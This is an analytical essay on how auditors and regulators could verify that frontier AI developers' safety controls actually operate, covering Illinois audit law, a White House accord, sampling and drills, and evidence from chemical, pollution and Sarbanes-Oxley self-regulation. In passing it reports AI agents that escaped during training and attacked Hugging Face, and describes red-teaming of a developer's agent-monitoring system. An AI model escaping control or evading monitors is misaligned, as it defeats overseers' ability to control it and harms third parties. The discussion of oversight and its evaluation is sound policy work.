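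The assessment of controls could be the most valuable part. A developer can do well on compliance by promising very little, as Gallagher expects Anthropic to do with its California document. But an auditor who must report on whether the safety officer has any power has to look beyond the framework's wording. If the law had applied to OpenAI in June 2026, an auditor would have had reason to report that the on-call staff lacked a clear rule for stopping a test, even if OpenAI's framework had never promised one.

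The audit does not cover the developer's duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the Act. The auditor would encounter these duties only indirectly, for example through the framework's account of how the company responds to incidents.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage AI risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. The Act permits such a demonstration but does not guarantee it. An undemanding auditor could read the company's policies, interview a few managers and sign the report. Illinois offers some protection by requiring the report to describe its methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a regulator could tell if the auditor had not examined any logs.

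### Independence and access to the report

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear, for example, whether the free model access that METR and Redwood Research accepted from OpenAI would disqualify them from auditing the company. It also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't expressly bar auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit.

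The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and model security, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to support her conclusions if someone later challenged them.

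Only the developer is sure to have the full report. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. If they request the report, the Act still gives them access only "with redactions". The Act also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

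The developer can redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify what it removes. This limit goes further than any of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study, none of which included a commitment to let outside evaluators report without suppression. But the 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and the Act does not bar the developer from disputing a draft before then.

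A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework. An unfavourable audit isn't itself a violation, but it would give the attorney general a list of deviations to investigate, so developers have a reason to want an auditor who finds few deviations.

### Who may audit in California

In 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. New York's and Illinois's registers instead list the companies that need inspecting.

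A June 2026 version of AB 1405, which CalMatters summarises, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to set up the register of auditors. If the signed law kept that date, Illinois developers may have to choose their first auditors before the register exists.

Registering auditors also does not by itself require developers to be audited. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to carry out. SB 53 contains no such requirement, so under that definition AB 1405's standards would not have applied to a frontier developer's voluntary audit of its framework. CIO Dive's account of SB 813 likewise describes a way to carry out assessments but no duty to undergo them. The two laws may improve future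 audits, but they do not appear to give California any evidence yet about whether OpenAI or Anthropic follows its framework.

A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. As of July, according to DLA Piper, Illinois was the only state whose AI law required an independent audit.

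### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily committed their companies to outside audits by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will maintain controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and keep the models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator will each check that the controls are "operating as intended". A board committee will oversee the controls, receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the problems they find are fixed.

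On paper, the accord is close to a sensible system of internal control. It addresses operation directly, which a published framework may not do. It also covers training, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been easier to stop than after they had escaped. A board committee that used its powers would make the controls enforceable inside the company.

But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Trump's description of it as "morally binding" does not make it enforceable in court. The accord does not name an auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The published commitments also give no date for the first audit, no rule on who may see the report and no penalty for dropping the plan.

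The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a signatory publicly claimed that an independent auditor was checking its controls when no auditor existed, a state could argue that the company had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk. That argument would not apply to a company that quietly hired a lenient auditor. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Illinois has already written the audit into law, but not the board committee.

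### Testing a control by sampling

Neither the Illinois Act nor the accord specifies how an auditor should test whether a control operates. Financial auditors often use sampling, which should work well for AI controls that run frequently, such as OpenAI's new rule giving staff an hour after an alert to pause the work or show that it was a false alarm.

An auditor would start with the monitoring system's log of alerts, because the company's file of resolved cases would omit any alert that everyone ignored. She would check that the log was complete, perhaps by looking for gaps in the serial numbers, and decide in advance what counted as a failure. Then she would draw alerts at random and look for a record, made at the time, showing that somebody had paused the work or established that the alarm was false within an hour. An alert without such a record would count as a failure, even if an employee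 remembered dealing with it.

Suppose she draws 25 alerts at random and finds no failures. If staff mishandle a share *p* of all alerts, the chance that all 25 pass is (1 − *p*)^25, which equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 11%. This is fairly weak assurance, because even if staff mishandled one alert in nine, she would still have about a 5% chance of finding no failures.

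| Events sampled, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failure among 60 alerts would raise the upper bound from about 5% to about 8%. The auditor would also want to know why the failure happened, because a mistyped time stamp is much less worrying than an alert that nobody had the authority to act on.

Whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable depends on the number and severity of the alerts. If the system produces 1,000 alerts a year, 50 would be mishandled, and OpenAI's experience on 27 June suggests that even one can matter. It would make sense to check every severe alert and sample the rest.

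The result also applies only to events in the log the auditor sampled. She can learn little about the week before a launch from sixty alerts in a quiet month, and no sample of alerts will include misconduct that the monitor missed. She could test for missed misconduct by running the monitor on transcripts in which she knows an agent misbehaved.

### Launches are too rare to sample

Sampling is much less useful for auditing a launch gate, the control that holds back a dangerous model until the company has met its safety requirements. A developer might launch four major models in a year. The auditor can examine all four launches, but she also wants to know whether the gate would hold for the fifth. Even if the four were a random sample of the company's decisions, four clean results would still be compatible with a gate that fails half the time.

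The evidence may be even weaker, because a launch gate is tested only when a model fails a requirement and executives want to release it anyway. If all four models passed easily, the auditor has seen no such case.

An auditor can learn more from a walkthrough, in which she follows one launch from the first test result to the release and asks each person involved to show her the files and messages they used. She might find that the safety team received the results the evening before the launch, or that its approval came after the model was already public. A walkthrough can also show who would have received an objection and who could have ignored it.

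A drill can simulate an event that has not yet happened. With the board's permission, the auditor might insert a false result above the danger threshold shortly before a planned release, then see whether anyone holds the model back. A few people would have to know about the drill so that they could end it before it caused real damage. Drills can also test, for example, whether the only person who can stop a training run answers the phone at night.

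Re-performance would let the auditor check the evidence behind a decision. She could repeat the dangerous-capability tests on a stored copy of the model and compare her scores with those the executives saw. She could also try to publish a model through the release system without the required approval. If the system blocks the attempt, it will probably block the next one too, unless someone changes its settings.

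Auditors in Illinois might have trouble doing some of this work. The Act gives them access to necessary "materials", which clearly include records, but a developer could argue that the term does not cover running tests on a model or attempting a forbidden release. The European Commission has a firmer right to such tests because it can demand the same access as the developer's employees.

A drill puts no revenue at risk, so executives who respect a hold during one might lift it when a competitor has just released a better model. The auditor should also find out who can override a hold, how often someone has done so and whether the board was told. The auditor can also examine smaller decisions about internal access, modified models and exceptions to security rules, since a developer may make hundreds of these each year. If the safety staff have never won an argument about any of them, they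 are unlikely to win one about the company's most important launch.

### No agreed standard

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI safety has no accepted equivalent, and the Act does not direct any official to write one. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and disagree about whether it had substantially complied. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to develop standards together, but they would be writing the rules for their own audits.

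This is a serious objection to auditing whether a company's safeguards are adequate, but a weaker one to testing whether a control operates, because auditors can test the control against the company's own rule.

The company's rule has to be specific. If it requires only a "timely" response to alerts, the auditor has to invent a time limit or accept the company's. Legislators could solve much of this problem by requiring every framework to state the trigger, the responsible person and the deadline for each important control. They wouldn't have to settle any scientific dispute to do this.

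### Too few qualified auditors

Illinois will have to draw on the same small pool of independent experts as California and the European Commission. A developer looking for an auditor in 2028 may have only a few candidates, and the best of them may have a conflict of interest.

But the Act probably covers only about ten companies, so a few good teams could audit them all. Much of the work also doesn't require rare expertise. An experienced security auditor can check access settings, alert logs and approval dates, and bring in specialists to repeat the capability tests. Illinois allows this because the auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting with AI safety experts, but its auditors don't all have to be experts themselves.

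A small market has another disadvantage that is harder to fix. If a firm has only two or three possible clients, losing one could ruin it.

### The client pays

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The ban on payment by results stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different auditor the following year. An auditor can recognise this risk without any hint from the client. Experiments in other industries suggest that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a good deal.

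In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report and disclose conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish the report. An audit firm that approved a developer's controls shortly before a disaster would have trouble finding other clients, which gives auditors some reason to be careful. But damage to reputation is a slow way to correct poor auditing, because serious failures may be rare and readers see only the redacted report.

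The state could instead choose the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. It could collect the cost of audits the same way and assign each developer a firm from an approved list, which California's register might eventually provide. The developer would still pay, but it could not reward a lenient firm with another contract. Under the draft federal bill, the government would license the auditors, but developers would still hire them.

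Illinois could also have a second auditor repeat a few audits each year, so that every audit firm knows someone might check its work. The second auditor might struggle to find out what the first one did, because developers can currently stop auditors from copying records or taking notes away. Requiring developers to keep each auditor's working papers in a secure room on site would fix this without letting sensitive material leave.

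## Self-regulation measured in other industries

The first audits of frontier developers under the Illinois law are more than a year away, so nobody knows yet whether they will change anything. Researchers have studied similar arrangements in older industries, where they could compare what companies promised or reported with separate records of what happened. Four especially useful cases involve American chemical companies, American factories covered by air pollution law, Indian factories with outside auditors, and small companies listed on American stock exchanges.

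### The chemical industry's promise

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is probably the closest precedent for voluntary AI safety frameworks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created it in 1989. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies shared the blame when others were careless.

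Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but did not set the results companies had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing waste and pollution, but each chose its own target. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

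Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled anyone for this. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

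### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox's 2000 study used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. Plants calculate the figures themselves, but the law requires these reports whether or not a plant's owner has joined Responsible Care, so the data exist independently of that promise.

The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this got a worse score. They averaged each company's plant scores and checked whether members' scores improved faster than nonmembers'.

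The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and their scores improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996. In emissions data, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Comparing members with non-members makes it much less plausible that Responsible Care caused the fall in members' pollution, as someone who looked only at members might have concluded.

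The main problem with this inference is that companies chose whether to join. If companies that expected to have trouble cutting their pollution joined for protection, members would have improved more slowly even if the programme had helped them a little. King and Lenox tried to correct for this by comparing each company with itself over time. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

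Their data had other weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox also had to estimate the size of plants in earlier years from reported changes in production. According to an earlier draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, plants reported these changes so inconsistently that one whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

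In the published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) accounted more directly for companies' choice to join. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, but it shouldn't directly change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes when such pressure leads Dow to join, the programme is a likely cause.

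Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel out nearly four years of cuts.

This method fails if companies share what they learn between plants, because pressure in New Jersey could then reduce pollution in Louisiana without Responsible Care. The size of the estimate also depends on the data and the measure. The earlier draft used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. The 95% confidence interval for its main estimate ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so it was compatible with no effect. There is therefore only moderate evidence that Responsible Care increased pollution, but fairly strong evidence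 that it didn't greatly reduce it.

### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A simpler method that matched members with similar non-members gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show fewer accidents, but one is more than four times the other, so the direction is more reliable than the size. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define reportable work-related accidents as those that kill at least one person or put three in hospital.

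The programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion harms the company itself, by injuring staff, stopping production and attracting journalists, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. Companies might therefore have followed the safety codes out of self-interest and done little about the pollution code. The difference could also come from the statistical methods, since the two studies had to account in different ways for why companies joined.

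If self-interest is the explanation, AI developers should be better at preventing the theft of their models, which would cost them money, than at preventing slow or hidden harm to outsiders. Judging a whole safety framework by the part that is easiest to measure would also be a mistake.

### What outside certification added

By 2002, the association was changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members also had to have their management systems certified. Accredited auditing firms visited headquarters and plants. All members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

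Critics of the original programme had good reason to expect this to help. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often combine third-party compliance checks with pressure from governments or campaigning organisations.

But two studies found no clear improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants over the same period, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also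 found no significant effect.

The auditors' criteria are the most likely explanation. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, explains that a company had to show that it had a management system and was making progress, but did not have to keep its emissions below a set limit. A plant with a well-run system for setting and reviewing its own pollution targets could therefore have passed while polluting more than its neighbours.

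There are other possible reasons. According to the draft, government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, so members may have had little left to do that other companies weren't already doing. Members also knew about the change in advance, and any improvements they made before 2005 would have made certification look less effective. Serious accidents are rare enough that even a study of more than a thousand plants could miss a modest reduction.

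The null results suggest that auditing whether a company follows its own system may add little if the system doesn't require a particular result. The planned audits in Illinois will face a similar problem if a developer's framework promises very little. The results don't prove that outside audits are useless.

### When a regulator is watching

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But nuclear operators were few and faced less economic competition than chemical companies, so the regulator's role may not be the only reason for the institute's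 success.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested the regulator's role more systematically. They studied a sample of American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003, all subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They examined the conditions under which a facility's commitment to regulate itself led to better compliance practices and results.

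Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep commitments made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance and threats can therefore have opposite effects. A plant manager who expects regular inspections has a reason to keep working on compliance. But a manager who makes a promise because the regulator threatened a penalty may mainly want the threat to go away, and might lose interest once it has. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

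The main weakness of this inference is that regulators did not choose at random which companies to watch or threaten. They may have inspected large plants more often, and those plants may have done better because they had bigger compliance departments. They may also have threatened companies they already distrusted, so the companies' character rather than the threat could explain the broken promises. More frequent inspections can't explain why closely watched plants did better simply by uncovering more violations, because that would make those plants look worse.

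The finding about poor compliers is awkward for regulators, because the companies that most need reforming are the least likely to reform themselves. But it doesn't match every result from Responsible Care. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership had worse effects on relatively clean plants than on dirty ones. They suggest that clean plants were more likely to use the programme for show, while dirty plants learned from it or came under pressure from other members. Both findings could be right, because a history of breaking the law is different from a high level of pollution.

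This theory is hard to apply to OpenAI's new rules on alerts. The company announced them after a public break-in, while state attorneys general were investigating it, so they look much like a promise made under threat. But regulators are also watching OpenAI more closely than before. Based on Short and Toffel's results, the threat should make OpenAI less likely to keep the rules, and the closer scrutiny should make it more likely to.

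### Changing who chooses the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and send the results to its pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as frontier developers will in Illinois.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the trial to the new system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

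The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose one. It paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not reward a favourable report. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine particles such as soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would show compliance and still be believable.

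Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Emissions from plants under this system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. This was a modest change for the average plant, relative to how much plants typically differ, but it is good evidence that more honest reports changed what plants did and not just what the regulator knew.

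This is the most convincing of the four cases because plants were selected at random for the new system, so differences between careful and careless owners are unlikely to explain the result. The main uncertainty is which part of the reform worked, since the plants got all the parts together. If repeat measurements made most of the difference, a regulator could let companies choose their auditors and just check the auditors' work. If the method of payment mattered most, occasional checks would not be enough.

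How well the result applies elsewhere is also uncertain. A second team can check the first team's reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. The regulator had a clear legal limit and could punish plants that exceeded it. An auditor of a frontier developer can repeat some tests, but most risks have no legal limit to compare the results with.

The trial still helps explain why certification did so little for Responsible Care. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, and the reform gave them a reason to report it accurately, whereas Responsible Care's auditors examined management systems. An audit won't help if auditors can invent the results, and even an honest one may not improve much if it measures the wrong thing.

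### What managers leave out

At larger listed companies in the United States, the managers' report on internal financial controls can be compared with an outside auditor's. Congress required both reports in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a listed company to state each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires larger companies to have their outside auditor examine the controls and give a separate opinion, called an attestation. Auditors do this work under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB standard on testing the design and operation of controls.

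Managers have to report controls as ineffective if they find a material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts. The smallest companies, generally those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, need only the managers' statement. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's attestation requirement for these companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

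*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) studied what exempt companies gained and lost from 2007 to 2014. It found evidence that some of them had ineffective controls but did not disclose them. The exemption saved companies an estimated $388 million in audit fees. But companies that failed to fix their control weaknesses lost an estimated $719 million in future earnings, and undisclosed weaknesses delayed a fall of about $935 million in companies' market value.

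The last two figures measure different kinds of loss, so adding them would be misleading. Lower earnings make a company's owners poorer, while a delayed fall in the share price mostly shifts the loss to people who buy shares before they learn about the weakness. The loss of earnings alone was nearly twice the saving in fees.

The biggest problem for this study is that nobody outside the companies had examined controls at companies without an attestation, so Ge and colleagues had to infer the undisclosed weaknesses statistically. Small companies also differ from larger ones in ways that may affect their controls, such as having few accountants, and a statistical model may not account for all these differences. Auditors can miss weaknesses too, so attested companies are an imperfect benchmark.

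Managers may fail to report a weakness because they don't know about it. A company that tests its controls lightly will find few flaws and can honestly report that it knows of none. OpenAI's managers, for example, could probably have said sincerely on 15 July that they knew of no break-in at Hugging Face. An auditor's attestation makes known weaknesses harder to hide, and it also makes someone look for unknown ones.

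The published reports of frontier developers mostly resemble the managers' statement, and none of the state laws has anything like a settled definition of a material weakness. The Sarbanes-Oxley evidence suggests that some developers in this position will report working controls they don't have. We can't estimate how many from this evidence, because frontier developers are much larger than the exempt companies and attract far more attention.

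### Conditions that frontier AI lacks

All four cases had a comparison group, enough companies or plants to reveal a pattern, and an outcome that someone recorded regardless of whether a company kept its promise. Some cases met these conditions better than others.

| Case | Outcome recorded separately from the promise | Companies or plants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Toxic emissions and accidents that the law required companies to report | About 3,000 plants in each of the early studies | Plants whose owners had not joined |
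| Short and Toffel | Compliance with air pollution law | A sample of American facilities over a decade | Facilities under less surveillance or explicit threat |
| Gujarat | Measurements by a second team | 473 plants | Plants that randomly stayed in the old system |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Later earnings and share prices | Small listed companies over eight years | Companies whose auditors had to attest |
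| Frontier AI | Very few so far | About ten large developers | Almost none |

The most basic problem in measuring self-regulation in frontier AI is the lack of a measurable outcome. The pollution codes were meant to reduce toxic emissions, which can be measured directly. AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, but even a careless company would usually go a year without one. Smaller failures are more common, but developers have no standard way to count them, so OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control is hard to interpret.

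Even with a good outcome measure, the small number of developers would make it hard to tell whether controls work. Suppose that frontier developers had serious accidents at the rates implied by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's larger estimate for chemical plants, which are about 4.3 per 100 plants a year without Responsible Care and 1.3 with it. If accidents are independent, ten developers without effective controls would have about an 11% chance of going five years without an accident. Ten developers with controls as effective as the estimate suggests would have a 51% chance. Five years without an accident would therefore multiply the odds that the controls worked by less than five, even though the controls would prevent more than two-thirds of accidents. With 3,000 plants, one year would be enough to distinguish the two cases, because about 130 accidents would be expected without the controls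 and 40 with them.

A comparison group of developers is also hard to find. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries, nearly all companies tend to adopt a self-regulation programme at about the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. Frontier AI developers have followed this pattern, at first voluntarily and now by law. Illinois's audits will not create a comparison group within the United States either, because a developer is unlikely to run one set of controls for Illinois and a weaker set for Texas.

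In principle, researchers could compare developers just above California's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley exemption separates small companies from larger ones. But only one or two developers may be near the threshold at any time, and any difference between them could easily have another cause.

Randomisation would be more feasible, because even with ten developers a state could choose at random which audits a second team repeats, as the regulator in Gujarat did with measurements. This could reveal inaccurate audits without waiting for a catastrophe, although ten developers are too few to measure precisely how much the checks improve safety.

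An outcome measure is lacking partly because of how legislators wrote the laws. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because federal law already required chemical plants to report their emissions to a database that researchers could use. They warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, so outside researchers will not be able to compare a developer's incidents with its promises.

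## How to measure the gap once enforcement begins

Efforts to check whether frontier developers follow their own safety rules have so far produced evidence of very different quality. The table compares these efforts by the highest level each has reached: written rule, design, operation or consequence.

| Case | Highest level of evidence so far | Who could compel it | What it left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
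| Scores of public documents | Design, in places | Nobody | Whether any procedure ran |
| Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy | Design, plus one late test that Anthropic disclosed | Anthropic's board, which can also change the policy | Whether the old duty to pause would have held |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | Consequence | Nobody outside the companies | Who decided, and whether they would do it again |
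| SB 53 and OpenAI's frameworks | Written rule | California's attorney general | Whether OpenAI skipped safeguards or assessments |
| The Hugging Face intrusion and lawsuit | Operation, mostly of controls that failed | A court, if the case reaches discovery | Who could have stopped the tests |
| EU requests for information | Design, in the companies' own words | The European Commission | Whether records support the answers |
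| New York's register | None | The state's new office | Everything about controls |
| Illinois's audits | None before 2028 | Illinois's attorney general | How auditors will test controls |

The evidence so far has been more useful for finding weak controls than for confirming that any work. Readers of OpenAI's framework could see that its safety group had no veto, and the company's own timeline showed that an alert did not stop anything. But none of these cases has yet produced a record of a control preventing executives from doing something they wanted to do.

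The cases differ most in how legal power relates to the quality of the evidence. The pauses reached the highest level even though no outsider had ordered them. SB 53 has legal force but mostly produces text. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law provides disclosure of intent rather than verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The European Commission can demand much better evidence, but by early December it had not publicly done so.

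From 2027, regulators should have more evidence, including replies to the Commission, incident reports and perhaps OpenAI's internal records. They will need a way to judge how much each item should change their minds.

### What one piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence tells companies apart. It is the probability of seeing the evidence from a company whose controls work, divided by the probability of seeing it from a company whose controls don't:

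odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | working controls) / P(evidence | no working controls)

Suppose a regulator knows nothing about a developer and puts the chance that its monitoring works at 50%. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) If 95% of developers with working monitoring publish a framework, and so do 90% of those without it, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. Learning that the developer has published a framework therefore raises the regulator's estimate from 50% to about 51%.

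Now an evaluator arrives without warning and makes an agent do something the monitoring should catch. If 90% of developers with working monitoring would pass this test, and only 20% of the others would, the likelihood ratio is 4.5. A pass raises the chance that a developer's monitoring works from 51% to about 83%.

| What the regulator learns next | Probability if monitoring works | Probability if it doesn't | Chance that it works, starting from 51% |
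|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an unannounced test | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| Passes a test announced a month ahead | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Fails an unannounced test | 10% | 80% | 12% |

A month's notice removes most of the test's value, because a company without working monitoring has time to set it up. In this example, a failure is more informative than a pass, since few companies with good monitoring would fail.

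The answer depends heavily on the guess that 20% of companies without working monitoring would pass. If the true figure were 40%, a pass would raise the chance that monitoring works to only 70%. Evaluators could improve the guess by running the same test on systems where an earlier investigation had found the monitoring broken. Even a rough guess can show that another published document is much weaker evidence than a surprise test.

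Regulators can multiply several ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent among companies with equally good controls. A developer with a talented policy team may publish a good framework, do well in a survey and send the Commission a persuasive letter. All three might reflect the team's writing, so counting each at full value would overstate the strength of the evidence.

### Getting someone inside to run the test

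Unannounced tests require an evaluator with access to the company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, roughly the access an employee has to systems, staff and documents. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work this way.

METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. At least one would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis.

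Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control of the report and to take serious unresolved problems to the company's board. A permanent on-site evaluator would make surprise tests much easier, because her presence would not warn anyone that a test was coming. But developers can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, and METR's pilot apparently didn't examine whether anyone acted on the alerts.

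### Six indicators

Proposals for measuring AI governance still rely heavily on public or official documents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, includes indicators on how companies implement their commitments, how authorities handle incidents and how many organisations hold certificates. Its suggested sources are progress reports, official incident reports and certificate directories. These can show that institutions exist, but a regulator who wants to know whether one developer's controls work needs indicators more closely tied to that company's decisions.

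| Indicator | What it could show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records dated before the request | A procedure ran before anyone asked about it | Software can produce logs that nobody reads |
| Decisions that a control delayed or reversed | The control can overrule people who want to go ahead | Staff may refuse only trivial requests |
| Framework edits shortly before a launch | The company relaxes rules when they become inconvenient | Frequent launches put many edits near a launch by chance |
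| Agreement between answers to different regulators | The answers rest on the same facts | The same lawyer may have written them all |
| Staff reports | Problems reach people who can act on them | Silence may mean fear rather than safety |
| Time from event to detection | How long a failure could do damage unnoticed | Undiscovered events have no detection time |

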